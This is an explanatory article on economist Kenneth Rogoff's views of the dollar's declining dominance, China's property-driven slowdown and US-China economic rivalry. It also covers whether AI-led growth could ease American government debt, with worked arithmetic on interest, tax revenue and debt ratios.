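# Kenneth Rogoff on AI, the dollar and the rivalry between the United States and China

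## The dollar as a source of American power: Rogoff's account up to June 2025

Kenneth Rogoff is an American economist at Harvard University who works on exchange rates, government debt and financial crises. He was a researcher at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in the early 1980s, and chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, from 2001 to 2003. He is also a chess grandmaster. Many readers outside economics know him for *This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of financial crises that he wrote with Carmen Reinhart. Their work showed that economies recover far more slowly from such crises than from ordinary recessions. In May 2025 he published *Our Dollar, Your Problem*, a book about how the dollar came to dominate world finance and why he thinks its dominance is weakening. His later comments on artificial intelligence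 (AI) and China build on that book's account of the dollar.

### What dollar dominance consists of

A reserve currency is one that central banks hold as savings and that people use widely in trade and finance abroad. Central banks save in foreign money so that a country in trouble can still pay for imported oil and service its foreign debts in a currency that sellers and lenders everywhere accept. They keep most of their dollars in Treasuries, the bonds and bills of the American government, which pay interest. In a journal review that shares the book's title, *Our Dollar, Your Problem*, Mislav Brkić (2026) puts the dollar at 58 per cent of the world's reserves, the euro at about 20, the yen at 6 and the pound at 5.

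The dollar's role extends beyond reserves. The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2026), another review of the book, adds that most international trade, including trade in oil and other commodities, is in dollars, that some governments tie their currencies to the dollar, and that much of the back-office work of world finance runs through the United States. These practices reinforce one another. A Korean shipbuilder that sells in dollars will want to borrow in dollars, and the Korean central bank will then want a stock of dollars in case Korean firms run short. Economists call this a network effect, and it is Rogoff's main reason for thinking that the dollar will not lose its position suddenly.

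The arrangement dates from the end of the Second World War, when the United States produced perhaps 40 per cent of world output and largely dictated the terms of the new monetary system. Other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and their governments could exchange dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. President Nixon ended the exchange in 1971. Rogoff took the title of his book, *Our Dollar, Your Problem*, from Treasury secretary John Connally's reply to foreign finance ministers who asked what they should now do with their dollars. Europe moved away from the dollar during the inflation of the 1970s. But Rogoff told the economist Steven Davis (2025) that China, India and Latin America then opened up to world trade, and the dollar spread through all of them.

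Rogoff argues that the dollar will remain the leading currency but has been losing ground since about 2015. In a May 2025 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Era of U.S. dollar may be winding down*, he expected it to come down "a couple pegs", with nothing ready to replace it. As evidence, he cites the currencies that governments hold in reserve and those they use to guide their exchange rates. For years China held the renminbi, also called the yuan, at or near a fixed dollar price, so countries that traded with China had good reason to manage their own currencies against the dollar too. That reason weakens as China lets its currency move more freely. Rogoff told Bruce Edwards (2025), in *The Dollar Game*, that Asia makes up half of the dollar bloc, and that the share might have been a quarter or a third if China had dropped its peg sooner. He considers the long peg lucky for the United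 States, along with Greece's early admission to the euro, because the Greek debt crisis then set back the euro, the dollar's nearest rival, by years.

Rogoff finished the manuscript in October 2024, before Donald Trump won his second term, according to Will Dunn (2026) in *Kenneth Rogoff on the decline of the dollar*. He expected the dollar to follow much the same course under Kamala Harris, but he thinks Trump has sped up its decline. An early sign came in April 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. In most scares investors buy dollars and Treasuries, so the dollar rises and American interest rates fall. This time the dollar fell and rates rose, which Rogoff read as money leaving the country, though he warned Davis not to make too much of one episode. He thinks the United States will most likely stay first, "but it's a lot less fun than it was", as Europe and China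 become more important.

AI is at most a marginal subject in Rogoff's *Our Dollar, Your Problem*, which does not argue that the AI race itself might decide the fate of the dollar. No chapter title mentions AI, and the chapters on technology deal with cryptocurrencies and with central bank digital currencies, a form of electronic cash issued by a central bank. Mouhamadou Sy, reviewing the book for the IMF (2025), reports that Rogoff thinks a digital dollar would easily eclipse other countries' versions, partly because the United States leads in technology. AI came up in the interviews around publication, mostly as a possible way out of debt. The tagline of Conversations with Tyler's *Kenneth Rogoff on Monetary Moves, Fiscal Gambits, and Classical Chess* was a question about whether AI was America's only escape from its fiscal position.

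### Cheaper borrowing

The dollar's most measurable benefit to the United States is lower interest payments. Central banks and investors around the world want dollar assets, so more buyers compete for American government bonds and the government can offer less interest. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then the French finance minister, called this an "exorbitant privilege" in the 1960s. Private borrowers also get lower rates. In the Harvard Gazette, Rogoff gives the example of a household that pays 6 per cent on its mortgage and would otherwise pay 7.

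In June 2025 Rogoff told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is digging out of a crisis*, that the discount was worth between half a percentage point and a full point on a government debt of $37 trillion:

- 0.5 per cent × $37 trillion = $185 billion a year
- 1 per cent × $37 trillion = $370 billion a year

The true saving is probably somewhat smaller. About a fifth of the $37 trillion is money that one part of the federal government owes to another, such as the Social Security trust funds, and the interest on it never leaves the government. Excluding that debt reduces the range to roughly $150 billion to $300 billion. *Greenbacks Down, First Editions Up*, Howard Davies's review of the book, puts the privilege at 0.5 to 1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output. With debt at about 120 per cent of GDP, output is about $31 trillion, so Davies's range is $155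 billion to $310 billion, nearly the same as the reduced range.

If the discount vanished, the Treasury's interest costs would rise slowly, because it would pay the higher rate only on new borrowing, including what it borrowed to replace old bonds as they fell due.

The importance of the discount also depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In mid-2025, by Rogoff's figures, the ordinary ten-year Treasury paid around 4.5 per cent and the inflation-indexed one, whose yield is a real rate, paid a little over 2 per cent. That real yield had averaged about zero from 2012 to 2021 and had dipped to minus 1 per cent after the pandemic. In those years many economists concluded that rich countries hardly needed to worry about debt. Rogoff never accepted this, because real rates have tended to return to their trend over long stretches of history. At a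 real rate of 2 per cent, losing one percentage point of discount would raise the real cost of new borrowing by half.

Besides reducing interest payments, the privilege lets the United States sell safe bonds to foreigners and buy riskier assets abroad, such as shares and companies, which earn more on average. Charles Kindleberger, who taught Rogoff, called the country banker to the world for this reason. In an emergency, it can also borrow enormous sums with only a modest rise in interest rates, as it did in 2008 and during the pandemic.

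The dollar's dominance also has costs. Hélène Rey and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas pointed to an "exorbitant duty": in a crisis the dollar usually rises, so foreigners gain on what they own in America while Americans lose on what they own abroad. For Rogoff, the largest cost by far is military. He argues that no country keeps the dominant currency without a strong military, because military power gives Washington its influence in negotiations over how the financial system works. Davis was not convinced that defence spending should count as a cost of the dollar's dominance, because the United States would face the same threats without it. Rogoff partly conceded the point. The dollar explains only some of the gap between American defence spending, about 3 per cent of GDP, and Canada's 1 per cent, and he agreed that the dollar's benefits alone might not justify spending that much.

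### Sight of payments, and sanctions

The other two sources of power come from the payment rails, which are the banks, messaging networks and clearing systems that settle international payments. Suppose a refinery in China buys crude oil from Brazil and pays in dollars. The refinery's bank and the seller's bank may have no accounts with each other, but each keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The Chinese bank sends an instruction, usually over the SWIFT messaging network, and the banks in New York move the money from one account to the other. Although the oil never comes near the United States, the payment passes through institutions that must obey American law. Washington can therefore demand records of the payment and order the banks to refuse it.

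The record lets the United States see other countries' transactions. Rogoff says that American intelligence agencies rely heavily on financial data that no other government can match, and that foreign governments know this ("everybody knows that", he told Dunn). This helps explain why even friendly countries might want another way to move their money.

The power to refuse gives financial sanctions their force. By Rogoff's count, the United States was applying them to more than twenty countries in mid-2025. He values them chiefly as an alternative to war. He was a teenager when his generation was being drafted for Vietnam, thought about staying in Europe, and had friends whom the war ruined. He told Patel that Washington has used sanctions in place of military intervention "a few times". He did not name the cases, and the claim is hard to check because nobody can observe the war that would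 otherwise have happened. He also does not think sanctions work especially well, and in conversation with Davis he compared them to a medicine that wears off with long use.

Sanctions also erode the dollar power they rely on, because each round gives governments that might be next a reason to look for payment systems that Washington does not control. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China could see how the United States might sanction a large economy that opposed it, and Rogoff believes that China probably intends to blockade Taiwan at some point.

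### Why China fears for its payments more than its savings

China officially holds about $1 trillion in Treasuries. Rogoff, relying on a former student's estimate, thinks the real figure is nearer $2 trillion, with the rest held through intermediaries. Washington could freeze these holdings. Rogoff thinks China could manage without the money for a little while, but not without a way to pay its suppliers.

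A freeze would take away a country's stock of savings. That would be painful, but a country that covers its imports with current export earnings could keep buying them. Exclusion from the payment rails would stop the flow of money in both directions, so the country could neither collect its export earnings nor pay for imports. Its factories would run short of parts and fuel, however large its reserves were on paper.

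China has been moving reserves into gold. Rogoff notes that euros or Canadian dollars would offer less protection, because their issuers might side with Washington. He doubts that China will dump its Treasuries all at once, because it would not want to set off a global crash. Its more important work is building its own system for clearing payments, which it has partners willing to use. Iran sells it oil despite American sanctions, and some African and Latin American governments depend on China or do not mind who sees their transactions. Russia made similar preparations before it invaded Ukraine.

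The European Central Bank is also preparing a digital euro, faster than Rogoff had expected, and he says international payments are one of the motives. He told Alex Katsomitros, in *The dollar will remain king* (January 2026), that the digital yuan and the digital euro both serve to replace American "plumbing". The Trump administration has ruled out a digital dollar and instead promotes stablecoins, privately issued tokens that keep a fixed value in dollars. Rogoff does not expect stablecoins to stop the move to other payment systems.

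That same month he told Dunn that the United States now has about 80 per cent of the world's financial infrastructure and that in perhaps a decade it could have 40, with Europe and China at 20 to 30 per cent each. He did not explain how to measure such a share, so the figures are best read as rough estimates. The reasoning behind them is firmer. New payment systems cost far less to build than they did fifty years ago, and they do not require anyone to save in yuan. Traders could keep pricing oil in dollars while the payments cleared in Shanghai or Frankfurt. Sanctions that reached only a minority of the system would then lose most of their force, even if the dollar's share of reserves had barely changed.

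### Miran's objection

Trump's own economists saw the privilege as a burden. Stephen Miran, whom Trump chose to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued that reserve status has hollowed out American industry. Davies compares this with the conventional account, in which Americans spend more than they earn and foreign capital flows in to cover the gap, keeping interest rates low. Miran instead starts with foreign governments, which want dollars as savings regardless of what American goods cost. In his account, their purchases push up the exchange rate, American exports become too expensive, factories close, and the trade deficit follows. His remedy, which became known as the Mar-a-Lago Accord, was to press other countries into accepting a weaker dollar. One part of the plan, which Rogoff calls a default, would make foreign governments swap their short-term Treasury bills for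 hundred-year bonds that pay nothing until they mature.

Rogoff sees only "a grain of truth" in the argument that reserve status causes deficits. Reserve status changes slowly, while the dollar's exchange rate has swung up and down throughout its decades of dominance. Britain almost always ran surpluses when the pound was the leading currency, and it runs large deficits now that the pound is not. Both facts would be hard to explain if reserve status were the main cause of deficits.

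Rogoff also attributes the dollar's strength to technology, the explanation that matters most for the later argument about AI. "Tech makes the dollar stronger, make no mistake," he told Patel. Foreigners who want American software, or shares in the firms that write it, need dollars to pay for them. Those firms also compete with manufacturers for skilled workers and capital, which raises costs for everyone else. Biotechnology, farming and oil have the same effect. A country that excels in several industries will find it harder to make cheap goods as well.

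Rogoff also told Katsomitros that automation caused most of the factory job losses and that manufacturing has risen as a share of GDP. The second claim is wrong on the usual measure, which is the share in current prices and has been falling for decades.

The technology argument answers Miran's remedy better than his complaint. A software boom can price a factory out of its export markets just as foreign central banks can, and the harm to the factory's owner is much the same. But if technology is a large part of the cause, giving up reserve status would lose the privilege and leave much of the problem in place.

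This argument is about the dollar's price, though, so it may not extend to dollar dominance, which is about how widely the dollar is used. A high exchange rate does not by itself lead central banks to hold more Treasuries or traders to send payments through New York.

### The view from China, and the reviewers

On 9 June 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an exchange between Rogoff and Yu Yongding, a Chinese economist who once sat on the monetary policy committee of China's central bank. The newspaper's *Open Dialogue* presents them as discussing how the Trump administration had harmed the dollar and handed China "a golden opportunity". The newspaper asked them whether the yuan could take the dollar's place, and whether it should. The second question is a serious one for China because foreigners will save in yuan on a large scale only if they can buy and sell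 Chinese bonds freely and take their money home, and Beijing restricts such movements to keep control of its exchange rate and its people's savings.

Some economists now think China can avoid the choice because the yuan can become globally important without full convertibility, according to China Daily's *Fresh path seen for global RMB* (2026). You Jun, a senior Beijing legislator, ranks the yuan second in the world in trade finance and third in payments, Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Wider yuan use facilitates global trade*. But Jean Lu, who runs Standard Chartered's business in China, told reporters that there was "no way" the yuan would challenge the dollar during her career, according to Ang (2026), in *'No way' the yuan challenges the U.S. dollar*. These views can both be right, since a currency can be widely used in payments while central banks hold very little of it.

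Mahfuz Kabir (2026), in a review of *Our Dollar, Your Problem* from a research institute in Bangladesh, finds Rogoff's doubts about the renminbi as a world currency persuasive. But Kabir argues that these doubts may lead Rogoff to understate how much sanctions, Chinese supply chains and new payment systems can promote the renminbi's use on particular trade routes. This criticism applies more to the book than to Rogoff's interviews, in which he treats payment systems as central.

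*The US dollar is everyone's problem*, a review published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, criticises Rogoff's record. The reviewer credits him with calling the Chinese housing bubble early, but finds that he was late to accept that Asian countries had done well by managing their exchange rates, and late to see that Japan was treated unfairly in 1985, when the United States pushed it into a sharp rise in the yen. The review also criticises a 2010 paper in which Rogoff and Reinhart linked government debt above about 90 per cent of GDP to much slower growth. The reviewer says that the data contained a mistake, that correcting it changed the conclusion, and that slow growth may cause high debt rather than the reverse. Rogoff told Katsomitros that there was one error, that it made little difference, and that a 2012 paper without it reached the same result. His reply does not settle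 the direction of causation, which matters because he regards American debt as a leading threat to the dollar.

Davies reads the book's verdict on the dollar as "definitely maybe", because the case for decline is serious but nobody has a good answer to what would replace it. Brkić offers part of an answer. He criticizes Rogoff for comparing reserve shares at a single recent date, which misses how they have changed. Over a decade the dollar's share fell by more than ten percentage points, but the euro's hardly changed, and in recent years currencies such as the Canadian dollar, the Australian dollar and the Korean won gained. The fall supports Rogoff's claim that the dollar has passed its peak, but the gains by these smaller currencies fit less well with a world divided between the United States, Europe and China. They also suggest that much of the shift so far has done little to weaken Washington's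 power over payments, because the countries that issue these currencies are American allies and might well join future US sanctions.

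## China's slowdown and the American lead in technology: the interviews of April to June 2025

China's ability to rival the dollar depends partly on how large its economy becomes. In interviews between April and June 2025, Rogoff argued that China's growth had slowed for lasting reasons and that the country would take a long time to overtake the United States. He had told China's leaders much of this at the China Development Forum in 2016, warning that their building boom looked like the start of a classic housing crisis and that power over the economy was becoming too centralised. He told Davis that his view of Chinese housing was "way out of consensus" when he formed it.

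### Why investment stopped producing growth

China has invested about 40 per cent of its GDP for two decades, roughly double the rate in rich countries. Investment adds most to output where capital is scarce. The first motorway between two cities opens up trade between them, while the third saves drivers a few minutes. Economists call this diminishing returns, and Rogoff thinks it also explains why growth faded in the Soviet Union and Japan.

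By a rough calculation, a country that invests 40 yuan of every 100 it produces spends 4 yuan for each extra yuan of yearly output if it grows by 10 per cent, and 8 yuan if it grows by 5 per cent. China's official growth rate averaged almost 10 per cent from 1980 to 2012 and was 5 per cent in 2025. Rogoff told Patel that he thought true growth was well below 5 per cent, which would make the cost higher still. He pointed to falling prices and near-zero interest rates as signs of weak demand.

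Innovation can keep an economy growing after this point, because better methods get more output from the same machines and workers. But Rogoff said on Conversations with Tyler that China's rate of innovation had collapsed across the economy, except at the highest level. He attributed this to a decade of pressure on private firms, which he regards as the root of innovation. Venture capitalists in China had similarly told Patel that investors were holding back because the government might cancel a successful company's stock market listing.

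Households could also buy more of what China produces. Rogoff put consumption at 45 to 50 per cent of Chinese GDP, against about 70 per cent in the United States. Chinese families save heavily because public pensions and health cover are limited. The government restricts investment abroad and bank deposits pay little, so much of their savings has gone into housing. Now that house prices are falling, families feel poorer and spend less, just as construction is shrinking.

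### Overbuilding in the smaller cities

Rogoff's evidence comes from a series of papers he began publishing in 2020 with Yuanchen Yang, an economist at the IMF. He said on a Brookings podcast in April 2026 that China is secretive about vacancies and prices but proud of how much it builds, and that it publishes detailed figures on construction.

Rogoff and Yang (2023), in *A Tale of Tier 3 Cities*, used these records to estimate how much housing China had. They started from the floor space in the 2010 census, added each year's completed homes and subtracted an allowance for buildings wearing out. Their total for 2020 was 54.92 billion square metres, almost exactly the 54.91 billion in that year's census. The match depends on how long they assumed buildings would last. With a slower rate of wear, which they also tried, the total rises to about 62 billion, so if they assumed that buildings wear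 out too fast, they understated the overbuilding.

Most of the excess is in what the Chinese call third-tier cities. Rogoff and Yang put Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen in the first tier, 31 other large cities (mostly provincial capitals) in the second, and all other cities in the third. Some third-tier cities have several million people, and Rogoff compares them to Liverpool or to Rochester, New York, where he grew up. Third-tier cities produce about 60 per cent of China's GDP but have 78 per cent of its housing, and their population fell by 2 per cent in 2021. Rogoff and Yang expected their need for new building to shrink by roughly 30 per cent by 2035.

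Local governments had a strong reason to keep building. A 1994 tax reform left them with few taxes of their own, so they sold land to developers. According to *Overbuilt*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, land sales supply up to 43 per cent of revenue in tier-three cities. Beijing also wanted to spread people out rather than crowd them into a few megacities. Rogoff says he would have supported that aim in 2005, but the good jobs never came and young people did not want to stay.

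In Rogoff and Yang (2026), in *A Tale of Two Countries*, the question is how much property investment contributed to growth. A simple comparison of cities would mislead, because fast-growing cities attract more building. The two economists therefore estimated how much building each city would have done if it had merely followed the national property cycle, given how much it already relied on property. A single city has little influence on the national cycle, so this predicted investment is less likely to reflect the city's own growth. They applied the method to 298 cities from 2000 to 2024. Their estimates imply that an extra 1 per cent of a city's GDP put into property changed its growth rate by these amounts:

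- 2000 to 2008: 0.38 percentage points
- 2009 to 2014: 0.38 − 0.14 = 0.24 points
- 2015 to 2018: 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37 points
- 2019 to 2024: 0.38 − 0.44 = −0.06 points

The last figure is close to zero given the margins of error, so it is safer to say that extra building stopped adding to growth than that it reduced growth. The return also recovered between 2015 and 2018, when the government was paying to replace old shantytowns. That recovery fits poorly with the steady decline through the 2010s that *When Real Estate Stops Driving Growth* (Rogoff and Yang, 2026) reports from a separate calculation using ten-year windows.

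SCCEI's *China's Property Slump Can Curb Growth for Years* summarises the finding as a growth penalty of about 2 percentage points a year since 2019 for cities that rely more on property. But Rogoff and Yang's figure of 2.3 points measures how much the effect of property investment has worsened compared with before 2009. By the estimates above, a city that put 5 per cent more of its GDP into property than another grew only about 0.3 points slower.

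Falling house prices also hurt the economy by reducing consumption. Rogoff and Yang estimate that when prices fall by 10 per cent, Chinese households cut their spending by 1.5 to 2.3 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent in Japan after its property crash in the early 1990s. They attribute the difference mainly to the large share of their wealth that Chinese families hold in housing. They put this share at around 70 per cent, citing a 2019 central bank survey, although in 2023 they had reported a central bank figure of 59 per cent for 2019.

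They conclude that the slump has cost consumption worth 2 to 4 per cent of GDP. That range depends on which price data one believes. Official figures show a fall of about 20 per cent, while estate agents' data suggest a much deeper one. With household consumption at 40 per cent of GDP, the arithmetic is:

- A 20 per cent price fall cuts consumption by 3 to 4.6 per cent, or 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of GDP.
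- A 40 per cent price fall cuts consumption by 6 to 9.2 per cent, or 2.4 to 3.7 per cent of GDP.

Only the larger fall produces the headline figure.

Rogoff and Yang stress that all this happened without a banking crisis, which many economists had thought necessary for such a long slump. Anil Kashyap, who has studied Japan's crisis, doubts that the effects of house prices and lending can be separated so neatly. His example in Kashyap (2026), *Discussion of “A Tale of Two Countries”*, is a fall in land prices that makes some borrowers default. Lenders take losses and tighten credit for others, so part of what looks like a direct effect of house prices may come from lending. The objection matters more for what Beijing should do about the slump than for whether the slump is serious.

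Japanese home prices eventually fell by about 60 per cent. Rogoff and Yang think China is less than halfway through its own decline if it follows that path, and about two-thirds of the way through if it follows the milder American path after 2008. Caixin's *Why China’s Housing Slump Isn’t Another ‘Lost Decade’* (2026) calls the comparison with Japan mechanical and flawed. China is much poorer than Japan was, which may leave its cities more room to grow, but its population is ageing faster.

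### Whether new industries can take over

In the interview with Patel, Rogoff named AI, electric vehicles and green energy as other industries China can turn to, but called them "still tiny" compared with property and infrastructure. Property and its suppliers, such as cement and steel makers, accounted for about 26 per cent of demand in China in 2020, against 14 per cent in the United States. Adding infrastructure brings the Chinese total to nearly a third.

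Yicai Global's *IMF Raises China’s 2026 Economic Growth Outlook Amid Trade Truce, Policy Support* (2026) gives China's 2025 GDP as $20.1 trillion. If property shrank from 26 per cent of GDP to the American share, China would need about $2.4 trillion a year of demand from other sources, though part of this adjustment has already happened.

Rogoff gave no figures for the new industries, whose effect on growth depends on how fast they expand as well as on their size. An industry that makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 15 per cent a year adds 1.5 points to growth, enough to offset a 6 per cent yearly fall in an industry that makes up a quarter. The new industries could therefore sustain growth well before they match property in size. They would do less for workers, because modern Chinese factories are highly automated and employ far fewer people than building sites.

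The new industries also need customers. On the Brookings podcast Rogoff argued that China is too big to export its way out of its slowdown. Its external surplus has fallen from 10 per cent of its own GDP in 2010 to 2 per cent, but China has grown so much that the surplus is about as large as before relative to the world economy. For now, though, exports are still giving growth considerable support. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) says they made up for weak demand at home in late 2025. Robinson (2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecast for China again in July 2026, citing infrastructure spending brought forward, high-tech manufacturing and exports. Consumption was still weak. The new industries are plainly helping more than "tiny" suggests, but China still relies on infrastructure, where Rogoff sees the returns running out.

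### When China would catch up

Rogoff told Patel that China's GDP, converted into dollars at market exchange rates, might gain about 1 per cent a year on that of the United States. Patel thought China's GDP was then about 75 per cent of America's. Rogoff had believed it was lower and recalled a figure of around two-thirds for 2024. He had been about to predict 75 per cent for 2030.

If the ratio of China's GDP to America's starts at *r* and rises by a fraction *g* each year, the two economies will be equal after ln(1/*r*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. Patel replied that even people pessimistic about China expected its GDP to reach 125 or 150 per cent of America's by 2040. Starting from 75 per cent in 2025, the ratio would have to rise by about 3.5 or 4.7 per cent a year. At Rogoff's 1 per cent, it would be 77 to 87 per cent in 2040, depending on the starting point.

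| China's yearly gain on the United States | Years to parity from two-thirds | Years to parity from three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (Rogoff) | 41 | 29 |
| 2 per cent (close to the IMF's growth gap for 2026 and 2027) | 20 | 15 |
| 3.5 per cent (enough to go from 75 to 125 per cent by 2040) | 12 | 8 |

The lower starting point looks more accurate. China's output in 2025 was roughly 65 per cent of American output, which was about $31 trillion.

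The middle row comes from Newsquawk's *IMF* summary of July 2026, which lists forecast growth of 4.6 per cent for China in 2026 and 4.1 per cent in 2027, against 2.3 and 2.2 per cent for the United States. That is about twice the lead Rogoff expected. But these are real growth rates, which leave out inflation, while the ratio at market exchange rates also moves with prices and currencies:

yearly gain ≈ difference in real growth + difference in inflation + rise of the yuan against the dollar

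If China grows 2 percentage points faster than the United States but its inflation is 2 points lower, and the exchange rate does not move, the ratio stays the same. The IMF's forecasts therefore do not refute Rogoff's. Over decades, a currency usually rises if prices increase more slowly at home than abroad, so a lasting 2-point lead in growth would probably raise the ratio eventually. Rogoff doubts that the lead will last. He expected China to "stay in trouble" for five to ten years, and two years of forecasts cannot show whether he is right.

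### Which measure shows power

China's economy is already larger than that of the United States when measured by GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. A haircut or a bus ride costs much less in China, so converting Chinese incomes at the market exchange rate understates how much people there can buy.

In *Our Dollar, Your Problem*, Rogoff prefers market exchange rates for comparing the power of countries. A government that wants to import oil, buy foreign missiles or lend to an ally has to pay the world price, so low prices for domestic services such as haircuts do not help it. Patel objected that a war would be different. China pays its soldiers in yuan and builds its own ships and munitions, so it can field a larger force for the same money. If a soldier cost $60,000 a year in the United States and $15,000 in China, $600 million a year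 would support 10,000 American soldiers or 40,000 Chinese ones.

Rogoff agreed at once and explained that the book was about geopolitical influence, such as what a gift of money is worth to the country that receives it. In a conflict, he said, China's cheaper soldiers would matter, as would its shipyards, which he thought had about half the world market. Building merchant ships keeps yards and skilled workers available for warships, while a new American aircraft carrier takes many years. He suggested that the United States buy ships from allies such as South Korea. His market-share figure was an estimate from memory and covers shipbuilding in general, so it does not show how the two navies compare.

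Neither measure is designed to assess a country's capacity for war. Purchasing power parity reflects the prices of everything a country produces, including housing. Rogoff and Yang noted in 2023 that property would make up an even larger share of Chinese GDP at American prices, because China builds so efficiently. Purchasing power parity, the measure that makes China look strongest, therefore gives extra weight to flats that nobody needs. A military that depends on imported components must also pay world prices for them, if it can get them at all.

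### The American lead in technology

Rogoff acknowledged China's strength in soldiers and shipyards but told Patel that the United States was "way ahead" in technology. He called this America's current advantage and said losing it would hurt. He attributed the lead to a dynamism that other large economies had failed to copy. China was good at building things, he said, and had some amazing companies, but Americans were better at "the really creative stuff".

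He drew a similar contrast with Europe. On Conversations with Tyler, he said Europe had very few world-beating firms in technology or finance, and that its largest companies included luxury brands such as Hermès and Prada. He also blamed Europe's weakness on high taxes and capital markets that lack dynamism. He told Patel that European shares might do better than American ones from then on because Europe had so much catching up to do, but then hesitated because AI was concentrated in the United States.

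Outside AI models, there is little evidence that China is weak in original work. The high-tech manufacturing behind the IMF's 2026 forecast and the high-speed trains that Rogoff admires show that China can make advanced goods in quantity. They do not show where the ideas came from, so they neither confirm nor refute his claim about creativity.

Rogoff also made a stronger claim, that innovation has collapsed across the Chinese economy except at the highest level. He said that many measures showed this but did not name them. Economists often use productivity, meaning how much output a country gets from its workers and capital. Productivity falls when a country puts its capital into unwanted flats, even if its engineers are as inventive as before, so the housing bust could account for much of the decline. His exception also means that China could grow slowly for years while its best firms caught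 up with American ones in the technologies that matter most in a war.

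## Whether growth from AI can pay for debt and defence: the argument from October 2025

The American lead in technology also matters for government debt, because faster growth would make the debt easier to manage. In April 2025 Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts Conversations with Tyler, asked Rogoff for the most plausible way the United States could avoid any major fiscal adjustment, such as large tax rises or spending cuts. Rogoff said it was AI working "magically much better than anyone imagined", though he did not predict that this would happen. In that scenario, income from robots would pay for everything, and people who lost their jobs would quietly live on government transfers.

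Rogoff expected a large burst of inflation within five to seven years that would leave prices 20 to 25 per cent higher than if inflation had stayed at the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target. He put the equivalent figure for the post-pandemic inflation at 10 to 12 per cent. Inflation helps a government that has borrowed at fixed rates, because it repays in dollars that buy less. Rogoff told Patel that the last burst had taken about 10 per cent of GDP off the debt. A second would reduce the debt again, but lenders who had lost money twice would then demand higher interest. Washington would have to choose, and would probably raise taxes.

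Spread evenly, his forecast implies inflation of roughly 4.6 to 6.6 per cent a year. In a 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, *‘Don’t Hold Your Breath’ for the Return of Low Interest Rates*, he said that inflation had exceeded the target for more than five years and would probably do so for at least another one or two. That fits the direction of his forecast but not yet its size, since seven years of inflation one percentage point above target would leave prices only about 7 per cent higher than if inflation had been on target.

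### Why the gains may not reach the Treasury

In his October 2025 Project Syndicate column, *Will AI pay off the West's debts?*, Rogoff warned governments not to "bet the farm" on AI. He still thought that AI would eventually end the slow growth of rich countries, though shortages of electricity and skilled workers, and disputes over intellectual property, could delay it. His main doubt was about tax, because AI that replaces workers shifts income from wages to profits. Governments find profits harder to tax because the owners of capital are fewer and more powerful than workers and can move their money abroad.

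Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government collects 25 per cent of the first and 15 per cent of the second. AI then raises output to 110 and splits it equally:

- Before: 25 per cent × 60 + 15 per cent × 40 = 21, or 21 per cent of output
- After: 25 per cent × 55 + 15 per cent × 55 = 22, or 20 per cent of output

Output has grown by 10 per cent and revenue by less than 5. The tax rates are invented, but revenue will grow more slowly than output whenever capital is taxed at a lower rate than labour and its share of income rises. A government could respond by taxing profits more heavily, or by taxing consumption, which covers spending by both owners and workers. Rogoff's objection to higher taxes on profits is as much political as technical. He also thought tariff walls might keep capital at home but would eventually defeat their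 own purpose.

Rogoff does not treat the stock market as a growth forecast because of this same shift in income. "Don't confuse the market with growth," he said in Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally*. Share prices can rise because investors expect firms to spend less on wages, even if the economy as a whole grows little faster.

Displaced workers are the other large obstacle. Rogoff expects hundreds of millions of white-collar workers to become a political cause, as factory workers are now and farm workers were in the 1960s and 1970s. He called it "sheer fantasy" that a few firms could replace much of the workforce without upheaval. He had described to Cowen a way out in which people quietly accepted transfers, but by October he thought unrest was almost certain unless governments turned authoritarian.

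In 2026 Rogoff returned to the subject in *Kenneth Rogoff doubts that AI technology's contribution to tax revenues ...*, arguing that AI would probably worsen deficits before it improved them. He expected the United States, as a leader in AI, to face job losses early, and thought its politics too divided to manage them well. He also warned that "being rich has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt" and that if revenue did rise, politicians might simply spend it.

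### What growth does to the debt

Economists follow a government's debt as a share of GDP, and a short equation gives its approximate change each year:

change in debt ratio ≈ (*r* − *g*) × debt ratio + primary deficit

Here *r* is the real interest rate on the debt and *g* is the economy's real growth rate. The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, while growth reduces the debt as a share of GDP. If *r* equals *g*, these effects cancel out and the ratio of debt to GDP rises by the primary deficit.

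Michael Strain (2026) reports in *America will have to reckon with all that debt* that US government debt, excluding what the government owes itself, passed 100 per cent of GDP in 2026 for the first time since 1946. The deficit is about 6 per cent of GDP and roughly half of it is interest, so the primary deficit is about 3 per cent. The table starts from these approximate figures and assumes that growth and the real interest rate are both 2 per cent before AI has any effect.

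| Case | *r* | *g* | Primary deficit | First-year change in the ratio | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 2% | 3% | +3 points | 130% of GDP |
| AI raises growth by one point | 2% | 3% | 3% | +2 points | 119% |
| Interest rates also rise by one point | 3% | 3% | 3% | +3 points | 130% |
| Revenue also falls by 1 per cent of GDP | 3% | 3% | 4% | +4 points | 140% |

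An extra percentage point of growth slows the rise in debt but does not stop it. If interest rates also rise by one percentage point, the benefit disappears, and the lost revenue described in the earlier tax example then leaves the government worse off than it would be without AI.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect. It keeps the primary deficit at 3 per cent of GDP until revenue weakens, which assumes that spending grows as fast as the economy. Suppose spending apart from interest starts at 20 per cent of GDP and grows by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 3. After ten years it would be about 18 per cent of GDP. With revenue steady at 17 per cent, the primary deficit would have fallen from 3 per cent to about 1. This restraint would eventually help more than the extra growth does through the equation's first term.

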